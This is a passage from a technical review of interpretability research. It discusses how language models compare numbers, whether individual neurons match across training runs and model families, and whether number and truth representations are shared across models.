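Steering gave stronger evidence that the heads' outputs matter. Adding a multiple of the first direction to either head's output shifted the balance between "Yes" and "No" roughly in proportion to the amount added, and often reversed the answer. But every prompt used ">", so a direction for the word "Yes" would have produced the same results. Prompts with "<", such as "Is 1923 < 1987?", would distinguish a direction for the word from a direction for the comparison.

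Bhardia and colleagues patched the connections between pairs of heads to trace where the heads get their information. Head 20.12 had the largest effects, 0.15 through head 24.5 and 0.10 through head 24.7. It therefore already carries information that differs between the two prompts, but that information could be the numbers themselves rather than the result of comparing them.

### Neurons that promote "Yes" and "No"

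Bhardia and colleagues also measured how strongly each feed-forward neuron pushes the answer towards "Yes" or "No". Using the notation for neurons introduced at the start, neuron j's contribution is

a_j c_j · (u_Yes − u_No)

where u_Yes and u_No are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two answers. A positive result favours "Yes", and a negative one favours "No".

| Model | Neuron (layer.number) | Contribution |
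|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.9475 | +2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8338 | −2.23 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1114 | +2.01 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 22.310 | +3.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.806 | −2.99 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.2520 | −2.81 |

In Qwen2.5-3B, head 24.5 contributes most to neuron 30.9475 and head 24.7 contributes most to neuron 31.8338. Head 20.12 feeds both heads, so Bhardia and colleagues describe a circuit that splits into a "Yes" branch and a "No" branch.

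When there are only two possible answers, a single neuron could determine the answer on its own, which no neuron in GPT-2's year task can do. Because activations in Qwen models can be negative, the same neuron can favour "Yes" on one prompt and "No" on another. Having only two answers also makes the idea of two branches less certain, because raising "Yes" and lowering "No" have the same effect on which answer scores higher.

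These neurons are Boolean in that they affect a Boolean answer, but this doesn't show that they represent the comparison. They might promote the same words whatever the question. Bhardia and colleagues did not test them on other questions or report any experiment that removes them. The evidence for neuron 11065 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct is stronger, because Ahmad and colleagues tested it by patching.

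### Four Qwen models, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia and colleagues repeated the patching and the plots in all six models. The last column of the following table gives the first layer whose input visibly separates "Yes" prompts from "No" prompts, followed by the model's number of layers. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Top head (effect) | Second head (effect) | Separation visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
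| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8 | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | 18 of 28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | 25 of 36 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7 | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | 23 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7 | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | 19 of 28 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 98.1 | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | 13 of 32 |
| Gemma2-9B-Instruct | 99.8 | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | 18 of 42 (partial) |

In the Qwen models, the groups separate about two thirds of the way through the network, just after the layer with the most influential head. In Llama and Gemma, they separate about two fifths of the way through, before the layer with the most influential head. Bhardia and colleagues infer that the top heads in Llama and Gemma amplify a signal that other components have already produced. They argue that no small set of heads stands out in these two models, and conclude that the circuit is consistent within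 the Qwen family but not universal.

The claim about heads holds for Gemma, where the top scores are low and close together, but not for Llama, whose top head has 2.6 times the effect of the next one. That ratio is larger than in any of the Qwen models, so if Qwen2.5-7B counts as having a localised circuit, Llama should too by this measure.

The Qwen circuits are also less alike than the conclusion suggests. Qwen3-1.7B closely resembles Qwen2.5-3B, with head 15.9 feeding both 17.1 and 17.11. But the strongest connection between heads had an effect of only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. The Qwen3-4B figure may reflect an error, since the main head is 22.5 in the patching results, but the list of connections has 22.6. For Qwen2.5-7B, the top head is 18.5 in the main text but 18.15 in the table of scores. Bhardia and colleagues say the split into "Yes" and "No" branches is consistent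 across the Qwen models, but they list neurons for only two of them.

The difference in timing is better supported, but it may have causes other than the model family. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 1923 into "192" and "3", so the first token of each number is enough to decide nearly every comparison. This could let Llama finish earlier, but it can't explain Gemma's timing, because Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, as Qwen's does. Instruction tuning is another possible cause, since the Llama and Gemma models are labelled as instruction-tuned and the Qwen models are not.

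Bhardia and colleagues did not trace connections or measure neurons in Llama and Gemma, because they had no clear set of heads to start from. They acknowledge that both models might have a comparison circuit too widely distributed for their methods to find, but maintain that their finding of non-universality still holds. The formula for a neuron's contribution doesn't depend on finding the heads first, so they could have looked for "Yes" and "No" neurons in all six models. Because they didn't, their results don't show whether such neurons are specific to Qwen.

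### Where the comparison takes place

The heads Bhardia and colleagues found may not do the comparing. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on prompts ending "The maximum of 60 and 10 is", mostly with two-digit numbers, and found that the model compares the numbers at the position of the second one, before the end of the prompt.

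Hindupur and colleagues looked for directions that would change the answer when swapped between prompts. Where the directions of greatest variation had little effect, they trained new ones to change the answer. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) had used a similar method to swap intermediate Boolean values between prompts in Alpaca. A trained direction can change the answer through a shortcut the model doesn't normally use, so it helps that Hindupur and colleagues also identified the heads and neurons involved.

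Although the numbers lie on a curve in layer 13, a single direction carries the size information that the comparison uses. Head 14.14 copies the size of the first number, y₁, to the position of the second, y₂. The residual stream there then contains

v₁ f₁(y₁) + v₂ f₂(y₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are nearly perpendicular directions, and f₁ and f₂ generally rise with the number. The two sizes act like coordinates on a plane, and a straight line across it separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is. Swapping only the position on this plane produced the predicted answer in 81% of cases when the first number differed between prompts and 95% when the second did.

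Feed-forward neurons in layers 14 and 15 then compare the numbers. Some neurons in layer 14 compare them only within a limited range, and others detect which range the numbers are in. Neurons in layer 15 combine these results to make the comparison over the whole range tested, responding positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it isn't. Hindupur and colleagues found twelve important neurons, six in each layer. When they held these twelve at their values from before the swap, swapping the position on the plane had much less effect.

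The layer-15 neurons are the clearest examples so far of neurons that turn two quantities into a Boolean. Together they write to a direction that records which number is larger, but not its value. When the researchers copied activations from a prompt with 60 and 10 into one with 3 and 10, the model answered "3". The copied activations carried the information that the first number was larger, and the model then retrieved the first number from its own prompt.

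Most of these experiments show sufficiency but not necessity, and Hindupur and colleagues accept that the model may reach the same answer in other ways.

In the version of Qwen2.5-7B that Bhardia and colleagues studied, the most influential heads are in layers 18 to 20, several layers after the comparison neurons. If both versions work alike, these heads probably move an already computed result to the last position. The same could be true of heads 24.5 and 24.7 in Qwen2.5-3B. The plots would then show when the answer arrives at the end of the prompt, and Llama and Gemma might differ from Qwen only in moving it there earlier. This is a hypothesis, because the two studies used different prompts and differently tuned versions of the model. Repeating the patching at the position of the second number in all six models would test it.

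### Do the same answers need the same circuit?

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Patching* that researchers can find systematically different circuits for the same task depending on how they alter the prompts. Bhardia and colleagues' swap changes both numbers as well as the answer, so a head that only carries a number forward can score highly. Hanna and colleagues changed only the start year. This difference is one reason not to compare their GPT-2 circuit with the Qwen heads component by component.

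*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026), a single-author preprint, offers a more even comparison by testing three models with about a billion active parameters on the year task. Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE were all 99.6% accurate. In each model, Xu chose the five heads that attended most selectively from the last position to the start year and replaced their outputs with averages. Accuracy fell by 68.6 percentage points in Pythia, 0.6 in OLMo and 4.6 in OLMoE. Removing random heads from the same layers had almost no effect.

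These figures overstate the difference, because accuracy changes only when a wrong answer scores higher than the right one. The average gap between the scores of later and earlier years fell from 5.0 to about 3.0 in OLMo, and from 4.8 to about 2.5 in OLMoE. The five heads therefore mattered in all three models, but OLMo and OLMoE had enough support from other components to keep giving the right answer. OLMoE also lost 6.0 points of accuracy when Xu removed a set of heads that attend to the previous token. Removing the corresponding heads lowered OLMo's accuracy by 0.2 points and did not lower Pythia's.

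Xu's results support Bhardia and colleagues' claim that equal accuracy doesn't imply equal circuits. But two models can rely on different heads and still follow the same steps. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examined how Pythia models choose the right name to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The overall algorithm stayed the same during training and across model sizes, even when individual components changed. That study covers a different task and only one model family, but it shows why finding that different heads matter in two models isn't enough to establish that they compare numbers differently.

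## Matching individual neurons between training runs

Two models may have some matching neurons even when they depend on different attention heads for the same task. To test this directly, researchers run both models on the same text, record every neuron's activation, and look for pairs of neurons, one from each model, that are active on the same tokens. In the GPT-2 study that distinguished the four senses of "shared", Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of GPT2-medium this way. The versions differed only in their random seed. They repeated the comparison with GPT2-small and Pythia-160M.

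### Excess correlation

Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a collection of web pages, books, research papers and code. They computed the Pearson correlation ρ between the activations of each neuron i in one model and each neuron j in another. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall exactly in step and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The best match for neuron i is the neuron j, in any layer, with the highest correlation.

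A high correlation is not enough, because with almost 100,000 candidates a fairly good match may turn up by chance, and some signals are spread over a whole layer. To allow for this, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates the layer. Each resulting unit is a random weighted sum of the original neurons. They found the best match among these mixed units as well, and subtracted it:

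ϱᵢ = (1/|M|) Σₘ [ max ρ(i, j) over neurons j of m − max ρ(i, j) over mixed units j of m ]

The sum runs over each model m in M, the set of the four other models. The result is the neuron's excess correlation. Gurnee and colleagues count neurons above 0.5 as universal, but acknowledge that there is no principled threshold.

Two invented neurons show the effect of the baseline.

| | Model b | Model c | Model d | Model e | Average |
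|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron P, best match | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Neuron P, baseline | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Neuron Q, best match | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Neuron Q, baseline | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

P has an excess correlation of 0.62 and counts as universal. Q has a fairly close counterpart in every model, but random mixtures of neurons also correlate with it fairly well, so its excess is 0.31 and it does not count as universal.

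Because the formula averages over four models, a neuron could pass with three excellent matches and one poor one. This seems uncommon. For the universal neurons in GPT2-medium, the best and worst of the four matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

### How many neurons match

| Model | Feed-forward neurons | Excess correlation above 0.5 | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16 |
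| GPT2-medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27 |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26 |

The paper also gives 1.23% for GPT2-medium, which doesn't quite match its count of 1,253. In the journal version's abstract, Gurnee and colleagues give only a range of 1–5% for all the models.

One explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer for the high figure in GPT2-small is that larger models have fewer universal neurons. But Pythia-160M is the same size and has less than a third as many, so size can't be the whole explanation. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, which may raise its figure because the method lets several neurons share a match. If one model has three near-copies of a neuron and another has a single version, all three copies can count as universal. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many apparent duplicates they found, including 105 neurons for the marker at the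 start of a text. Few of the apparent duplicates had nearly identical weights, so they may differ on rarer inputs.

Universal neurons also tend to have large weights, and they are usually inactive but occasionally strongly active, as one would expect of neurons that detect something specific. The activations of other neurons, measured before the nonlinearity, mostly follow roughly a bell curve. A neuron's best match tends to be at a similar depth in the other model.

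These results concern feed-forward neurons. Some of the earlier studies of counting and grammar used coordinates of the residual stream instead. There is less reason to expect those to match between training runs, because the residual stream has no privileged basis. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.14 when each coordinate is paired with the most correlated one in another model.

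### What activates the matched neurons

Gurnee and colleagues examined many of the universal neurons by hand, then wrote several hundred automated tests to sort them into families. Each test gives every token a yes/no label, such as whether it contains a digit, and calculates how much of the variation in a neuron's activation v the label y explains:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

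Here β is the share of tokens with the label "yes", and σ² is the variance. The score is 1 if the activation depends only on the label and 0 if the label doesn't help predict it.

Neurons in the largest family each respond to a particular word or part of a word. Other neurons respond to the previous token, such as whether it contained a comma, or to a topic, such as places in Japan.

The clearest Boolean cases are neurons that respond to negation. Gurnee and colleagues found them using labels from spaCy, a program that analyses grammar. The labels mark negating words such as "not", so the neurons are best understood as detecting these words. Such neurons could supply the information about "not" that Zhou and colleagues saw attention heads copy to the negated concept, but Gurnee and colleagues did not test this.

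Position neurons are the clearest numerical family, judging by activations, and are concentrated in the first three layers. Their existence is a little surprising because GPT-2 already adds a learned position vector to each token's vector at the start. Gurnee and colleagues found them with a separate test, the mutual information measure that Voita and colleagues had used on OPT models.

The yes/no labels would miss most neurons that represent the value of a number. A periodic neuron like those in GPT-J, responding to 7, 17 and 27, would score poorly on a test for whether a token contains a digit, because it is inactive on most tokens that contain one. Finding it would require a label for "ends in 7".

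### What the matched neurons do to the output

A neuron's output weights can be specific even when its activations are hard to describe. Gurnee and colleagues used these weights to group neurons by the tokens they promote or suppress. *Prediction neurons* raise the scores of a related set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged, while *suppression neurons* lower the scores of such a set. *Partition neurons* divide the whole vocabulary in two, for instance by raising the scores of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest. Almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of these types.

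In the best numerical example, one neuron in GPT2-medium raises the scores of years (integers from 1700 to 2050) and another lowers them. Other neurons promote or suppress single-digit numbers. These neurons affect whether the next token is a certain kind of number, but a neuron that raises 1732 and 1987 equally can't help the model choose between them. By contrast, the neurons in GPT-2's "greater than" mechanism raise the scores of some years more than others.

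Suppression neurons, which lower the probability of a set of tokens such as years, are active far more often when the next token does belong to that set. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that they respond when a year, for example, is plausible but not certain. If several neurons promote years and several suppress them, each with its own errors, their sum could estimate the probability of a year better than any one of them does. A researcher who knew only a neuron's output weights, or only the texts that activate it, would misunderstand what it does.

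Prediction neurons become more common after about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons outnumber them in the last layers. This pattern was almost the same in all five versions of GPT2-medium and similar in Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A common pattern across layers is a weaker kind of sharing than a match between individual neurons, because two models could have equal numbers of suppression neurons in a layer and use them on different tokens.

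Some neurons affect the output without promoting particular tokens. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT2-medium has large output weights, but they have almost no direct effect on the token scores. When Gurnee and colleagues fixed its activation at higher values, the final normalising step shrank the differences between all the scores. The model usually became less certain, while the ranking of the tokens stayed largely the same. A neuron in the previous layer had the opposite effect, making the model more certain. On a question the model already gets right, a neuron of this second kind raises the probability of the right answer and lowers that of the wrong one. It could therefore pass the selection procedure in *Truth Neurons*, which used only correctly answered questions, without carrying any information about truth.

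### Why a truth neuron could have been missed

Gurnee and colleagues report no family of neurons for truth value, and Li and colleagues did not match their truth-linked units between models. This is only weak evidence that truth neurons are not universal.

The labels that Gurnee and colleagues describe are based on the spelling of tokens, grammar, and the source and topic of the text, and none marks whether a statement is true. The matching doesn't use labels, so the 1,253 neurons matched in GPT2-medium could include a truth neuron that no one has recognised.

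Even with a suitable label, the score would tend to be low because most tokens don't complete a statement that can be checked. As an invented example, suppose 1% of tokens complete a false statement, and a neuron's activation averages 10 on those tokens and 0 on all others, with a variance of 1 in each group. The neuron separates the two groups almost perfectly, but the label explains only about half of the variance in its activation. The difference between the averages contributes 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99, out of a total of 1.99.

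The models are also small. GPT2-medium has about 410 million parameters, and Marks and Tegmark found that even the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 grouped some statements by surface features rather than truth. A better test would run labelled true and false statements, both affirmative and negated, through a larger model and calculate the AUC of each universal neuron. Matching the neurons would take most of the work, because it requires several large models that differ only in their seed, and these are expensive to train.

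### When universal neurons appear, and what removing them costs

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the matching on five GPT-2 Small models at three points during training, using 5 million tokens of text. The table gives the percentage of neurons that counted as universal at each of three thresholds.

| Training steps | Threshold 0.4 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 |
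|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

The threshold affects the share of matching neurons far more than the stage of training does. Lowering it from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share by almost five, so the figure of "1–5% of neurons" depends as much on the threshold as on the models. The figures at 0.5 are somewhat higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found. One possible reason is that Nandan and colleagues compared the reference model with one other model at a time, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over four.

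Nandan and colleagues conclude that universal neurons appear early and increase steadily. But they first measured the share of universal neurons a quarter of the way through training, when it had already reached 83% of its value at 300,000 steps. Most of the increase therefore happened before the first measurement, and the data can't show when.

More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. Neurons in layers 3 to 5 changed status more often. Some of these changes may be trivial, since a neuron whose excess correlation falls from 0.51 to 0.49 no longer counts as universal.

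To measure how much the neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues set them to zero and compared the model's predictions before and after. Zeroing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially and made them worse, while zeroing all the others had little effect. The paper shows the size of these effects only in charts.

Taken literally, the second result means that GPT-2 Small can lose about 94% of its feed-forward neurons with little damage, which is hard to believe. The control may have removed only a sample of the other neurons, though the paper describes it as all of them. Even with samples of equal size, removing universal neurons would tend to do more damage because their weights are larger, so each one can change the residual stream more. A fairer control would remove neurons from the same layers with equally large weights.

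Nandan and colleagues did by far the most damage when they removed the universal neurons in the first layer. The neurons for particular words are concentrated in the first two layers, where Gurnee and colleagues think they add detail to each token's original vector. Removing them would alter what every later layer receives, whatever the task. Nandan and colleagues did not remove one family at a time, so the effect of removing only the neurons for negation or years is unknown.

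### Other architectures and larger models

Models that differ only in their seed have the same architecture, training data and tokenizer, so comparing them can't show whether neurons would still match if any of these changed. The shared tokenizer is a particular concern because the most common universal neurons respond to single tokens. A neuron that responds to one token in GPT-2 may have no exact counterpart in a model that splits the same text differently.

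Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared neurons across the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families. The largest pair was OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. Because the models use different tokenizers, the researchers split the text only where both models have a token boundary, and averaged each neuron's activations within each span. If one model has a single token for "1987" and another splits it into four digits, the span is the whole number. The averaging then loses the second model's separate responses to each digit.

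They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most highly correlated neuron, and called matched neurons *Rosetta neurons*. They set no minimum correlation, so a pair with a correlation of 0.3 can count, even though its excess could never reach 0.5. But if three near-copies in one model resemble a single neuron in another, only one of the three can match it. Their counts are therefore not comparable with those of Gurnee and colleagues.

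The number of matches R grew with the average number of neurons x in the two models as

R = c · x^α

with α between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models had between 40,000 and 2 million neurons, a fiftyfold range. With α = 0.6, fifty times as many neurons give about ten times as many matches, so the share falls to about a fifth of what it was. Untrained networks produced very few matches. When Dravid and colleagues shuffled the text positions in one of the two models, only 20 to 100 matches remained. The matches therefore come from shared responses to the text, and the trend was similar when they required a neuron to match in three families.

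They explain the falling share by how cleanly a neuron represents one property. Let s be the variance in a neuron's activation that comes from a property both models represent, divided by the variance from everything else, and let s′ be the same ratio for its counterpart. If the rest is unrelated in the two models, the correlation between the neurons is

1 / √[(1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)]

If the shared property accounts for 90% of the variance in both neurons, s is 9 and the correlation is 0.9; if it accounts for 25%, s is 1/3 and the correlation is 0.25. In their model of training, more properties have a clean neuron of their own in larger networks, but the number of properties mixed together in the remaining neurons grows faster.

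The formula also shows how two models could share information about truth without matching truth neurons. If truth accounts for a quarter of the variance in many neurons of each model, and each model mixes it with different features, a probe could read truth accurately from either model, but no pair of neurons would come close to an excess correlation of 0.5.

Two models' predictions can also become more alike while the share of matched neurons falls. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much the predicted probabilities differed between seeds during training. The predictions of larger models diverged, then grew more similar again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) examined attention heads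 that attend to the previous token in Pythia models. Across models of different sizes, these heads developed on more similar schedules when both models were large. Results from small models with different seeds may therefore underestimate how similarly large models behave and develop.

In larger Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, a higher proportion of the texts that most strongly activate the matched neurons are code or mathematics. Dravid and colleagues tested one neuron in Pythia-6.9B that seemed to respond to JavaScript and had a match in OPT. They used its average activation to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. An unmatched neuron from the same layer that also seemed to respond to JavaScript scored 0.09, compared with 0.06 for random selection.

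The JavaScript neuron is a Boolean neuron in the broad sense, since its activation follows a yes/no property of the text. Of the Boolean neurons with a match in another model family, it is the best tested. Dravid and colleagues did not run a similar test for truth, negation or the value of a number. Their mathematics category consists of generated exercises, so a neuron active there could be responding to either the format of the questions or the quantities in them. Changing the numbers while keeping the wording the same would help show which.

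## Comparing truth and number codes across model families

Two models can share a code without having any neurons in common. In an invented example, models A and B both place the numbers 0 to 3 on a circle with a period of 4, but B starts 45 degrees further round.

| Number | A, unit 1 | A, unit 2 | B, unit 1 | B, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
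| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Neighbouring numbers are 1.41 apart and opposite numbers are 2 apart, and all distances and angles between numbers are the same in both models. But A's first unit is highest for 0 and neutral for 1 and 3, while each of B's units takes only two values and separates two neighbouring numbers from the other two. The highest correlation between a unit in A and one in B is 0.71. With more units it would be much lower, typically about 0.06 after a random rotation of 4,096 units that vary equally and independently.

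The excess correlation that Gurnee and colleagues used would be close to zero here, because B's units would match A's no better than random mixtures do. Their finding that few neurons match between training runs therefore doesn't show whether the models share a code. Researchers can test this by comparing quantities that a rotation preserves, or by fitting a map from one model's activations to the other's.

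### Number embeddings in Llama, OLMo and Phi

In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. Input embeddings are the vectors a model looks up for each token before any layer acts on them. For each model, the researchers computed the cosine between every pair of number embeddings, then measured how closely the rankings of these cosines matched between models. Rotating a model's embeddings would not change the result.

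Every pair of models represented numbers more similarly than 1,000 random tokens found in all the vocabularies, although the Phi models were less similar to the others. Random tokens are a weak baseline because numbers have an obvious order and differ in length. Two models that only grouped numbers by digit count could also be more similar on numbers than on unrelated word fragments.

In a second comparison, Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the models share periods. They used a Fourier transform to split each model's embeddings, taken in numerical order, into waves of different frequencies. The 63 strongest frequencies were the same in all eight models. The researchers chose 63 because it was the longest list with perfect agreement, so the perfect score is partly a result of that choice. Even so, two random lists of 63 would share only about eight frequencies if there were about 500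 to draw from, as there would be for 1,000 numbers. Agreement weakened in longer lists, and beyond about 250 frequencies it was higher for random tokens than for numbers.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether probes for numbers transfer between layers of the same model, but not between models. Their probes match activations to a pattern of sine and cosine waves for each number. Probes trained on all but one of a model's layers were 95% to 100% accurate on the missing layer if it was an intermediate one. The researchers held back 100 numbers from training, so the probes had not simply memorised each number. Probes trained on a single layer also worked well on nearby layers, but not on the first or last. The paper calls the representations of different models "interchangeable", but between families this means only that the embeddings have similar cosines and the same strongest frequencies.

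These probes also worked outside arithmetic. Štefánik and colleagues took recipes, legal dates, medical codes and word problems, replaced the numbers in them with random ones, and read the numbers from the activations of six models. Most probes were more than 90% accurate. Probes trained on ordinary text also worked on bare sums, but probes trained on sums did worse on ordinary text. Researchers who study number codes only through addition may therefore find features specific to addition.

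A revised version of the paper adds evidence that the code affects answers. When three models got a multiplication or division wrong, the researchers moved the activation towards the wave pattern for the right answer. With the best layer and strength for each case, this corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. All the models were trained mainly on English, so it is unknown whether the match extends to models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, which group large numbers by ten thousands.

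### Frequencies that need no model

Matching frequencies are weaker evidence of a shared code than they appear. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every pretrained model tested, including several non-transformers, and in older word vectors such as GloVe. The peaks appeared even without a model, when each number was represented only by how often it occurs in the training text. A likely reason is that people write round numbers more often than nearby numbers.

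A peak at period 10 shows that the average embedding depends on the last digit. It doesn't show that the last digit can be read from the embedding of a particular number. Fu and colleagues illustrate this by placing numbers on a line:

e(n) = A · (last digit of n) + B · (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0, every number ending in 7 is at position 7. With B = 20, 7 stays at position 7, but 17 moves to 27 and 27 moves to 47, with numbers with other endings in between. On average, numbers ending in 7 are still 4 further along than numbers ending in 3, so the peak at period 10 is just as high. But a linear classifier can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so its accuracy on the numbers from 0 to 999 is at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

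Fu and colleagues therefore tested whether linear probes could read the remainder when n is divided by T, which is the last digit when T = 10. They corrected each probe's accuracy for guessing:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The κ score is 0% for guessing and 100% for a perfect probe. For the last digit, a κ of 85% means an accuracy of about 87%.

### What produces a readable number code

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, removing one source of information about numbers at a time.

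| Change to the training | κ for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| Only eight numbers visible together | 77.2 |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Only two numbers visible together | 53.0 |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0 |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers replaced by a sequence from other documents | 28.8 |
| Each number replaced at random, keeping overall frequencies | about 0 |

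The frequency peaks were nearly identical in all eight rows, but the readable code depended on the words and other numbers that occur near each number. Training text therefore explains much of the code, though number frequencies alone explain only the peaks.

Models trained on the same text did not always learn the same code. An LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, had a higher peak at period 10 than the transformer, but its κ was near zero. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, raised the LSTM's κ to 39%. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, did almost as well as the transformer.

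The optimiser, the rule for updating weights during training, mattered less. Switching from Muon to the more common AdamW lowered κ from 85.4% to 72.1% in the transformer but raised it from 76.7% to 80.1% in Mamba-2.

To study the tokenizer, Fu and colleagues trained models from scratch only on addition. Llama 3's tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three digits. When two groups add up to more than 999, the sum wraps round like numbers on a circle, so 700 + 600 leaves 300 and carries 1. Models trained to add numbers of up to nine digits learned almost perfectly readable remainders for division by 2, 5 and 10 with both optimisers. When every number and sum fitted into a single token, no sum wrapped round. The codes then varied with the optimiser and random seed, and the remainders were close to unreadable.

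Models trained on addition in base 15 learned readable remainders for division by 3, 5 and 15. So the periods of 2, 5 and 10 that many models share come at least partly from decimal notation, although Fu and colleagues used only two seeds for the main addition experiments.

They also tested eight pretrained models, five of which are shown in the table. Each figure is the κ, in percent, for the remainder after division by the number in the column heading.

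| Model | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | −3.5 | 98.5 | −9.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 100.0 | 34.3 | 99.7 | −7.1 | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 5.7 | 99.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 | −10.2 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 84.4 | 99.9 |

Probes can read information about the last digit in all the models, but their results for division by 3 and 7 differ greatly between models. The models must have more than a single circle with a period of 10, because the probes separate odd from even numbers almost perfectly. Odd and even digits alternate around such a circle, so no straight line could separate them. The probes can't show whether a model uses several circles or a separate direction for each last digit, because both codes would score equally well.

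Even if two models had the same code, their later layers might use it differently, and the Qwen, Llama and Gemma models seemed to differ in how they compared two numbers.

### Truth directions in fourteen small models

Vicidomini's preprint has the broadest comparison of truth codes across model families, covering fourteen models from six families: Qwen2.5, Llama (including TinyLlama), Gemma 2, OLMo 2, Phi and Granite. It uses only affirmative statements, unlike the polarity test in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

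Vicidomini compared models by how truth directions for different kinds of fact are arranged within each one. Directions from two models can't be compared directly, because the models have different axes and often different numbers of dimensions. The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset of true statements with false alternatives, and covered 33 relations such as a person's mother tongue, a product's manufacturer or a place's continent. For each relation, Vicidomini took 60 pairs of sentences that differ only in the answer, and found the direction along which the activations at the final full stop differed most. Taking the cosine between every pair of the 33 directions gives 528 values per model, which rotating the model's axes would not change. The arrangements in two models match if relations with similar directions in one also have similar directions in the other.

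The measurements contain noise, because a different sample of sentences gives slightly different directions. Vicidomini therefore measured how well each model agreed with itself across four samples, and divided the agreement between models A and B by

√(r_A · r_B)

where r_A and r_B are the models' agreements with themselves. If these are 0.80 and 0.90, the highest agreement one could expect is about 0.85, so an observed value of 0.68 becomes 0.80.

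After this correction, agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models, averaging 0.798 and ranging from 0.488 to 0.983. These figures include only relations for which the direction had an AUC above 0.6 in both models. Models from the same family agreed slightly more (0.861) than models from different families (0.786). Vicidomini puts this difference at 3.8 standard errors, which probably overstates its reliability because each model appears in 13 of the 91 pairs.

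The agreement is clear, but it may not be about truth. The labels "true" and "false" only determine which end of each direction counts as true. If many pairs for one relation contrast French with English, the main direction may represent that contrast, and requiring an AUC of at least 0.6 does little to rule this out. Directions for "mother tongue" and "official language" could then be similar in every model because both relations have languages as answers.

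Vicidomini offers two controls against this explanation. At the embedding layer, all 528 cosines were exactly 1, which Vicidomini takes as evidence that the later blocks build the arrangement. But every sentence ends in the same full stop, so before the first block the two sentences in a pair have identical activations there, and no difference from which to compute a direction. The other control is better. In an early block, the average agreement between models was only 0.027, though information about the answer may barely have reached the full stop by then.

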